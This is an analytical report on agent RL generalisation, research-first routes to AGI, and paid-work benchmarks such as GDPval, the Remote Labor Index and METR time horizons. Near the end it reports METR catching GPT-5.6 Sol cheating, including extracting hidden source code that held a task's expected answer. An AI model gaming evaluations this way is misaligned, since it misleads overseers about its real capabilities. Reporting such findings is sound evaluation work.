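Unlike mathematics problems, jobs require an agent to take many steps and respond to what happens. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in five simple settings. The agent shops online in WebShop, answers questions with a search engine in SearchQA, makes items from the game Minecraft in TextCraft, does household chores in ALFWorld, and acts on a small grid in BabyAI. The table gives scores out of 100 for the larger of their two models, which has 7 billion weights.

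| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Agents gained about 41 points on average in the environment where they had trained, but only 3.4 in the others. Still, training with a search engine raised the score in the online shop from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because the agent had learned to write better searches and pick out important details.

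Training in BabyAI, however, cut the score in the shop to 10.3. BabyAI gives the agent a list of possible actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to rely on the list. A simulated office could cause the same problem if it gave the agent help that a real office wouldn't.

Xi and colleagues also trained agents in one environment after another. An agent that moved from WebShop to TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly better than an agent trained only in TextCraft, and its WebShop score hardly changed. After training in all five environments in turn, agents did about as well as those trained on a mixture of them from the start. A developer can apparently keep adding skills to an agent without it losing many of its old ones.

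But adding skills did not reliably prepare agents for environments they had never seen. An agent trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in the shop, and further training in BabyAI reduced this to 23.0. The models were small and there were only five environments, so the results are weak evidence about a leading model trained in thousands. They do show that learning many tasks is different from gaining general ability.

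### Does the practice have to be work?

Surge's simulated computer-parts shop provides some of the best public evidence that training on one job can improve performance on other tasks. After training in the shop, GLM 4.6 improved from 68.7% to 76.1% on a separate test of retail customer service, and from 18.8% to 25.6% on a set of 108 long tasks. The long tasks included managing servers and grading students' assignments, which have little to do with selling computer parts. Mehta and colleagues attribute the gains to the realism of the shop and the quality of its tasks.

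Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, because they didn't train another copy of the model on puzzles or a cruder simulation. They list that comparison as future work. Surge also sells environments, so it has a financial interest in the answer. The tests also overlap with the training, since all of them require a model to use software tools.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, suggests that the realism of a training environment may not matter much. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. One was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck. Training on Sokoban prepared the model better for a simulated science laboratory than training on ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld's household chores look much more like the laboratory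 tasks.

Liu and colleagues found that training transferred better from environments that gave the model more information to process and required more complicated planning. Four environments are too few to establish this, but the team also tested part of the explanation directly by adding small amounts of irrelevant information to what the model saw, without changing the tasks. The model then did better in unfamiliar environments. Real offices are full of irrelevant information, which may be one reason realistic simulations help, but a puzzle designer could add it much more easily.

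*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) also supports this. It compared two versions of a model with 8 billion weights, one trained on 25,000 real problems from coding contests and the other on 20,000 artificial problems in four different environments. The version trained on artificial problems did better on mathematics tests, which neither version had trained for. Variety seems to have mattered more here than realism or quantity.

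The number of environments also matters. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights became better at unfamiliar tasks with software tools as the number of training environments rose from 50 to 75 and then 85. The second increase helped less, and the paper suggests that the later environments may have overlapped with earlier ones. But the second increase also added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first, so it is weak evidence that the benefits of variety run out.

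Developers can also try to directly teach models how to learn. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that practised finding and applying information to solve mathematics problems. Compared with the untrained model, it scored 4.5 percentage points higher on reasoning with specialist knowledge and 1.2 points higher on applying unfamiliar systems of rules. The practice improved these general skills without using paid work, but the model did worse at carrying out procedures, which is a large part of many jobs.

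None of these experiments compares simulated work with other training at the scale leading laboratories use. Someone could train two copies of a leading model with the same computing power, one on hundreds of jobs and the other on games, puzzles and scientific problems, and test both on jobs neither had practised. If the second copy did as well as the first, a developer could leave paid work out of RL without losing generality.

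## Could automating AI research alone lead to AGI, or must AI first work across the economy?

A laboratory could concentrate on training AI to do one job, AI research, rather than every kind of work. An AI that did this job well might discover a way for models to learn new skills without thousands of practice tasks for each one. The laboratory could then reach AGI while people still did almost all other work. Critics reply that AI can't learn to cope with the world from inside a data centre and must first work across the economy.

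### The research-first route

Forethought's essay *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) divides the route into three phases. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In the first phase, developers carry on as they do now until AI matches people at AI research, which Forethought defines as the point where a company would make about as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers.

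The second phase is a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised feedback loop in which AI improves AI software ever faster without needing more chips. AI might still be bad at many other jobs during this phase. In the third phase, the company uses the new learning methods to teach AI thousands of occupations.

The plan depends on the automated researchers finding a method that needs much less data to learn a skill. Forethought estimates that today's language models are trained on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. If a new method needed no more examples than a person does, a model could learn a job from ordinary records of people doing it.

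Forethought expects AI to learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. But a developer could stop before then, with a system that could learn those jobs but hadn't yet. That system might already qualify as AGI under Chollet's definition, which is based on efficient learning, but it would not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter until it had learned enough occupations to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

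OpenAI has set dates for the first phase. In October 2025, Altman said the company was aiming for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, as Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) narrows the second date to March 2028 and says the automated researcher would work under human supervision. OpenAI's reasons include cheaper AI and faster safety research, neither of which requires replacing workers outside the laboratory.

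### How much AI research is automated so far?

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built its AI "research intern", a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

This doesn't mean the agents contributed three times as much as the people, since an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful. People intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

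Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a different measure, an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

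Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work reached AL5, the level at which an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and describes it as a prototype.

The share of research work that AI leads can rise much faster than the research speeds up. Suppose a project takes 70 hours of coding and 30 hours of checking. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 37 hours instead of 100, which is only 2.7 times faster. Even instant coding would leave 30 hours of checking. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where checking code has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

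Public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development either, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges. Some of the evidence therefore comes from asking staff, which is unreliable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

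In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested research ability more directly. They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. The papers weren't public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The original authors then reviewed the agents' results as if for the conference.

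The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither spent half of its $3,000. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. The AI reviewers never gave a favourable review in dozens of rounds of revision.

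Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach. Developers have since released stronger models. But the results fit OpenAI's description of an intern that needs direction. Agents have beaten human experts at tasks where a single number measures success, such as making a small language model train faster, but the agents in this study failed at deciding what was worth testing and when to start again.

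### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback loop would have to be. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. In a simplified form of their model, this happens if

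$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

- *r* is the return to research: the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1.
- *e* is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from an AI scoring one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.
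- *c* measures how much better algorithms improve AI. They estimate it at 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

With these values, *e* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

The best available estimate is lower, at about a 9% productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. The estimate assumes that all of that gain came from those 16 points and that it compounded with each point (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

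If research effort rises by 10%, algorithms eventually become 10% more efficient, which adds about 0.65 points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 9%, the better AI adds a further 6%, the next round adds less than 4%, and the increases keep shrinking toward zero. At 15% per point, the second increase is about 10% again, and above 15% each round is larger than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value may be further below the threshold. But the figure averages over a period when AI was becoming more useful for research, and the latest point may be worth more than the first. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

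The speedup might also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves that process, training will still need at least 50 units, so it can become at most twice as efficient. Progress would speed up and then slow down until AI could improve the other process too.

Even a lasting acceleration might not lead to AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could become excellent at mathematics, coding and improving its own test scores while improving slowly at work whose results are harder to check. They think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in both kinds of capability.

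Automating AI research could lead to AGI without an intelligence explosion. If AI only doubled the speed of research, people and AI together might still find a better learning method, though later than they would with an explosion.

### Research also needs experiments

Erdil and Barnett doubt that automating AI research alone would be enough for an explosion, because automated researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas. In their Epoch AI essay, they note that computing power for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing about three- to fourfold a year. These similar rates suggest that experiments matter, but they don't show whether extra researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments.

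Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If AI researchers became 1% cheaper relative to computing power, a laboratory that wanted to keep its costs down would use σ% more of them per unit of computing power. A standard formula for research output with two equally weighted inputs is

$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}+\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

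Here *Y* is research output, *L* is the amount of work human and AI researchers do, and *K* is the computing power available for experiments. All three start at 1.

Erdil and Barnett suggest 0.7 as an example value for σ, which makes ρ about −0.43. If computing power stays at 1 while the number of researchers grows, *L* raised to this negative power shrinks towards zero. Output then approaches (1/2) raised to the power 1/ρ, or about 5.

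| Researchers, compared with the start | Research output, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 |

A laboratory with unlimited AI researchers and no new chips would therefore do research only about five times as fast, because most of the researchers would be waiting to run experiments.

The value of 0.7 comes from a study of labour and equipment in US manufacturing, not from AI research, and the result depends heavily on this value. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited researchers would only double output. At 0.9, they would multiply output by 512, and at 1 or more, output would have no limit. Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate for AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a later attempt at one was inconclusive.

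Computing power wouldn't stay fixed either. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. In the formula, doubling both researchers and computing power doubles output. More efficient algorithms might also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, though this gain is limited because some algorithmic improvements work only in larger models.

Erdil and Barnett reply that AI could speed up the chip supply only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor industry, and probably well beyond. That may be true, but chip factories already increase their output every year with human workers. The shortage of experiments is a good reason to doubt an explosion but a much weaker reason to doubt that automated research could reach AGI, because research that was five times as fast would still do ten years' work in two.

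### Does AI have to work in the world to understand it?

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes a different objection, which would apply even with unlimited computing power. He argues that automated research would not quickly produce an AI with superhuman ability in every domain, because the AI would have nothing suitable to practise on.

The first is that skill requires practice. Reed thinks AI's abilities are so uneven because models become good at whatever they get to practise. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on a bar exam and still be far from able to work as a lawyer.

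Second, the data for practising most work doesn't exist in a usable form. Programmers leave behind their code, but most other people leave only descriptions of what they did. A biography of a president doesn't record the thousands of decisions that won the election. Reed compares learning politics from it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because no method can learn from data that nobody has collected.

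Third, simulation can't replace real tasks, because automated researchers would have to judge whether a simulated task was realistic without knowing the real one. Even in programming, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that AI graders accept on one well-known test. AI that improves itself against such tests may raise its scores without becoming more useful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which gives the essay its title. The law is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

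Some information also doesn't exist until people act. No one can look up how many customers would come to a restaurant that hasn't opened, since the customers themselves may not know. Reed borrows this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets reveal knowledge no central planner could gather.

Reed therefore concludes that AI cannot become superhuman at most things until developers deploy it throughout the economy and persuade their customers to share data. He expects this to be slow and expensive.

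The last part of the argument works better for some jobs than others. A simulated restaurant could easily get its customers' tastes wrong, but someone writing a bookkeeping exercise can make up a set of invoices and know the correct total. Many jobs mix both kinds of work, so simulation could teach part of them.

Reed also sets a higher bar than AGI. His examples include curing Alzheimer's disease, designing killer drones and managing one of America's largest companies. Hardly any well-educated adults can do these things, so a system could match such an adult without being able to do them. Reed claims only that superintelligence won't quickly emerge from a data centre that has little contact with the rest of the world, not that it is impossible.

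### How AI could learn from being used

Patel agrees that some of the most valuable information appears only when people use AI for real work. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he complains that laboratories waste this information. They use between 30% and 50% of their computing power to run models for users, which does little to improve the models, even though laboratories could learn from this use what organisations want from AI and which mistakes it makes in their work.

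One way to use this experience is on-policy self-distillation. After a week on a project, a model has the whole week in its context and can make better decisions than it could at the start. Developers could train the original model, without that context, to make the same predictions as the experienced one. The lessons would then be stored in the weights and remain after the session ends. Nobody would have to write a grader for the project, because the experienced model would serve as the teacher.

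But training a model's weights usually takes an enormous number of examples. A feature in the programming tool Cursor learns from use to predict which edits programmers will accept, and it draws on more than 400 million requests a day for this one skill. A single company's accounts department will never produce that much data about how it works.

Patel also suggests, more speculatively, that AI could "dream" by building a simulation of what it has seen at work and practising in it. The game-playing program EfficientZero did something similar. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human beginner, because it played dozens of imagined games for every step in the real one. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, so dreaming could run into the same problem as Reed's restaurant.

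Patel imagines that by the end of 2027, an AI might work with someone for a week and then receive a thumbs up or down. If the week went well, the model would keep what it had learned, and the next user would benefit. AI would gradually spread from the tasks it had practised in training to related ones. The model would get real experience by working beside a person, without anyone having to lose a job.

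### Learning algorithms travel better than trained models

Forethought answers that objections like Reed's confuse a trained model with the learning algorithm that produced it. The model contains what it has learned, and usually does badly at anything very different. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same algorithm to master both games. Similarly, engineers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to process text, and later found that it also worked for images, sound and controlling robots.

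Forethought therefore expects automated researchers to develop a sample-efficient algorithm on digital tasks and then use it to learn real jobs. For example, they could develop it on coding and mathematics, then test whether it could also learn World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and badly designed government computer systems. If it could learn all of these, it could probably also learn to work in an unfamiliar office.

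Once it worked, collecting the data might be quick. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months while doing their jobs, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Doing this for the 743 occupations in the US database that involve using a computer would take 743,000 people. Paying each of them an extra $1,000 a month would cost a laboratory about $3 billion.

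Forethought's examples are less convincing about learning from little data. AlphaZero played an enormous number of games against itself, which was possible because the rules of chess and Go are simple to program. The transformer worked on images after engineers trained it on huge collections of them. Both examples show that a method can be useful in a new domain, but not that a method that learns quickly in one domain will learn quickly in another.

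The human brain is a better example. Forethought points out that evolution shaped it for hunting and gathering, and people now use it for string theory. But as Reed notes, evolution tested brains in the real world, on every problem that our ancestors faced. He argues that automated researchers in a data centre couldn't tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to test them on.

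Reed is right that researchers would need a test, but it needn't cover the whole economy. Human learning ability evolved before offices existed, yet it works in them. Forethought also expects researchers to test their algorithms on a few real tasks, and they can observe their own laboratory, which is a real workplace, as closely as they like. It is unclear how much variety the test needs. An algorithm might pass on twenty kinds of software and still fail with angry customers or a shy patient.

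### The bottlenecks Forethought accepts

Forethought argues that a lack of data won't stop an intelligence explosion, but concedes that it could delay one at several stages. Automating AI research might require large amounts of special training data. There is plenty of code to train on, but little data that shows good judgement about which research to do. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested lacked this judgement.

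New ideas would then create another problem, which Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models understand transformers because they have read millions of articles, tutorials and programs about them. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist for it. Models that learn slowly might understand their own invention less well than they understood transformers, and could fall back below the level of human researchers. They could write the missing material themselves, but that would take time and computing power.

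Data quality would also become harder to improve. Developers can now pay experts to demonstrate their skills, as OpenAI reportedly did when it hired former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples itself.

Forethought thinks these bottlenecks would slow every stage by a similar proportion, so progress would still accelerate. If AI would otherwise take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence, the bottlenecks might stretch those times to six months and six weeks. Forethought would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long as it would without them.

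This assumes that AI can work around its need for human data early on. One reader of Forethought questioned whether an explosion could start at all before AI learned about as efficiently as people do. Good researchers keep updating their judgement as a field changes, and an AI that learns slowly might not keep up. If the reader is right, AI would need a better learning method before the explosion could start, so it could not rely on the explosion to produce one.

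Companies might also refuse to share their data because they fear an AI trained on it would help their competitors. Forethought answers that a lab could offer a high price, or train a version that only one company could use. But it also gives an example in which even generous offers fail. Three firms supply the sandwich industry with bread, butter and cheese, and each makes $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profit rises from $3 to $9. If only two sell, the profit is $5, but the third firm can take $4 of that because nobody else can supply what it makes.

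If all three sold and split the $9 equally, each would get $3, so any of them would do better by holding out for $4. The two that sold would then share $1, less than the $2 they started with, so they wouldn't want to sell either. Forethought is unsure how realistic this is. A developer that wanted AGI could get around such a standoff more easily than one that wanted to automate the sandwich industry, because it could gather varied experience elsewhere.

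### Real experience without replacing workers

Even if Reed is right that AI needs wide experience of the world, that doesn't mean a developer has to replace the world's workers. Medical students need to treat patients to become good doctors, but they don't need to take over every hospital. Similarly, an AI might learn from a sample of real work in each occupation while almost all the workers kept their jobs.

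AI can get this experience by assisting people who remain responsible for the work, as in Patel's example, or by learning from volunteers who record what they do. Reed himself mentions that a laboratory could build its own factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors, though he expects this to be very expensive. The experience doesn't have to come from paid work either, since caring for a relative, repairing a bicycle and organising a village festival all involve ambiguous instructions and other people's preferences.

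Watching might not be enough, because practice includes making decisions and seeing what happens. An AI that has only studied recordings of a negotiator doesn't know how the other side would have reacted to a different offer. It would have to negotiate to find out, but it could do so in a few hundred cases with a person ready to step in.

The amount of experience matters more than the kind. If models keep learning as slowly as Cursor's feature does, a developer might need hundreds of millions of real interactions for every skill, and could get them only by selling AI across much of the economy. Some customers would use it to replace staff. Reed also thinks laboratories might take over whole industries to get the data. Even then, automation would be a means to AGI or a result of building it, and the developer would have no reason to continue automating once the model had learned enough.

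Reed also mentions that the economy may change as AI spreads, so that learning the next set of tasks requires having automated the last one. This would be a serious obstacle to automating everything. It matters less for AGI, because people count as generally intelligent without having learned the jobs of the future.

The research-first route involves automation from the start, since AI research is paid work. But AI research is a tiny part of the economy, so a developer who automated all of it would still be far from full automation and wouldn't need to have the goal of automating the rest.

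### What would settle the disagreement?

The most direct test would be to develop a learning method entirely on digital tasks and then try it in unfamiliar jobs. Researchers could give an AI and new human employees the same month of experience in jobs such as planning a warehouse's shifts, running a school office and arranging home repairs. If the AI learned about as fast as the people in most of these jobs, Forethought would be right about how well learning algorithms transfer. If it kept up only where the work resembled its digital tasks, that would support Reed.

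Some evidence should appear before anyone can run that test. If automated research is producing better learning methods, each new generation of models should need less data to learn a job it has never practised. Surge needed 1,000 tasks to raise a model's success rate in its simulated shop to 36.8%. If laboratories are still buying thousands of tasks per job when AI leads most of their research, the research-first route isn't working as planned.

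Comparing narrow progress with broad progress would also help distinguish Forethought's view from Reed's. Forethought thinks broad ability could lag during an explosion and then catch up within a year or so, once AI had real data to learn from. Reed would expect broad ability to keep depending on how widely companies used AI. High scores in coding and mathematics during the explosion would fit both predictions.

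A laboratory's success won't settle much if it has both automated research and millions of customers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. To separate their effects, developers could train one copy of a model on data from real use and another on the same amount of simulated data, with equal computing power, and then test both in jobs that appeared in neither set. A large advantage for real data would support Reed and Patel, but it wouldn't show how many workplaces the data had to come from.

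Testing Erdil and Barnett's objection requires a different experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and measuring their progress. Because this would be expensive, laboratories could vary the number of AI researchers instead of human ones. They could also ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If extra researchers alone brought little improvement, explosive progress on a fixed stock of chips would be unlikely, and developers would need more computing power to reach AGI quickly.

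## Are tests of paid work the best way to tell how general an AI is?

A developer that wants to automate the economy needs to know how much paid work its models can do, and tests of paid work are an obvious way to find out. A developer that wants AGI also needs to know how well its models perform on tasks nobody has prepared them for. If tests of paid work were the only good way to measure that too, every developer would need them to prove that it had built AGI.

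AI researchers used to test models mostly with exams and puzzles. A model answered questions about law or chemistry, each with one right answer, and every question counted the same. Tests of paid work use tasks people do in their jobs. Their designers select or weight the tasks by how long they take people, what those people earn, or what a client paid.

Weighting projects by their dollar value can change the result a lot. Suppose a model completes two freelance projects, worth $100 and $200, and fails at a third, worth $700. It has completed 67% of the projects but only 30% of the work by value.

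### GDPval: a day's work from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of this kind, covers 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. They come from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US national output. Within each sector, the test includes the occupations with the largest total wages, leaving out those in which less than 60% of the work is digital.

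Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quote that meets international health standards. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. The team priced each task by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage, so a seven-hour task in an occupation that pays $40 an hour is priced at $280.

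Another expert in the same occupation compares the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which is which. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. Each comparison took more than an hour, and experts agreed only 71% of the time. The team also couldn't hide every model's identity, because xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

When OpenAI released the test in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026) in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI. The score counts both wins and ties, and GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%. Two equally good professionals who tied just as often would each score 57%, so the graders generally thought the model's work was better than that of experienced people.

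Later results are harder to interpret. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published with the model in September, include other tests of professional work but not GDPval. In November OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra had gained 6.2 percentage points over its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Without a starting score, that gain doesn't show how the model compares with professionals. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, gave Claude Fable 5.1 a rating of 1,853 on its own version of GDPval. This is an Elo rating, as in chess, which ranks models against one another.

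### The Remote Labor Index: complete freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI took their test tasks from work that clients had already bought. For *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), they paid freelancers, mostly on the platform Upwork, for samples of past projects. They kept 240, each with the brief, the files needed to do the work and the freelancer's finished product. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000. One brief was for a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, and another was for an arrangement of "Singin' in the Rain" for particular instruments.

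In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate". In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5%. The *RLI* reports that 45.6% of the failed projects were of poor quality, sometimes "child-like", and 35.7% were incomplete. Some agents drew a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

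Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. By November the record was 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The two lower scores differ by about one project. The Center for AI Safety said that scores were doubling every three months and that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), on a Dutch news site, points out that the doubling has to stop soon because no score can exceed 100%.

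Completing a project doesn't necessarily save the client much money. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, and half the projects had cost $200 or less. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate how much cheaper the whole set of projects would be if each went to the cheapest worker who could do it, human or AI. If the model in the earlier example spent $90 on each project it completed, the client would save $10 on the first and $110 on the second, but the third would still cost $700. The model would have completed 67% of the projects but cut the total bill by 12%.

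Nobody lost a job to this test, because the freelancers had finished the projects and been paid before any AI attempted them. So even if performance on paid work were the only convincing evidence of AGI, a developer could collect it without replacing any workers.

### Why do the two tests disagree?

In February 2026, the best models scored 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, although human experts compared the models' work with professionals' work on both tests.

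| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by professionals for the test | Past freelance projects |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

Results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index probably differ mainly because the tests require different kinds of product. More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and most of the answers are text or office files. The Remote Labor Index has many multimedia projects because evaluators have to be able to judge the results by looking or listening. Language models are generally worse at multimedia work than at writing.

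Brand and Burnham also mention the longer projects, but length seems to matter less. In the July results, models were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken freelancers longer. They still couldn't do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours.

Scores also depend on the time and software an agent is given. The first agents had an hour for each project and lacked many of the programs a designer would use. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts. These changes must account for some of the rise in scores since launch. But Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and software than the first agents and still scored only about 4%, so a lack of time and software wasn't the only reason for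 the low scores.

A third test shows how much scores depend on the choice of tasks. *APEX-Agents* (Hsia, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) used assignments from investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The best model scored 24.0% at launch and 30% in February, although the tasks take experts only about two hours. The designers had revised the tasks to make them harder for AI and put irrelevant files among the useful ones.

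The 74% and 4% scores, like the 41.3% that Fable 5.2 scored in November, therefore measure performance on a particular collection of tasks. They don't estimate how much of the economy AI could automate.

### How long a task can AI complete?

To measure an AI model's "time horizon", METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has the model attempt the same tasks. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time people take, at which it succeeds half the time.

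Half the time is often not good enough. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is four hours, but its 80% horizon is only one. If a project consists of five four-hour tasks and needs all of them to succeed, the model will finish it about 3% of the time. With five one-hour tasks, it will finish about 33% of the time. (This assumes that each task succeeds or fails independently and that nobody corrects mistakes along the way.)

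The measure is less reliable for the strongest models. In May 2026, METR warned that the tasks it then had could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If a model completes nearly every task in a test, the test can't determine how far its horizon extends beyond the longest tasks.

Cheating also makes these tests harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. If they count as successes, the estimate includes work Sol didn't do, but if they count as failures, it may leave out tasks Sol could have done honestly.

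In November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relayed The Information's account that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model would be able to complete tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours, in around 20 months.

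The update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and models did much worse at these. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A person might need only a few hours for either task, so a horizon of a working week doesn't mean that AI can do everything a person can do in a week.

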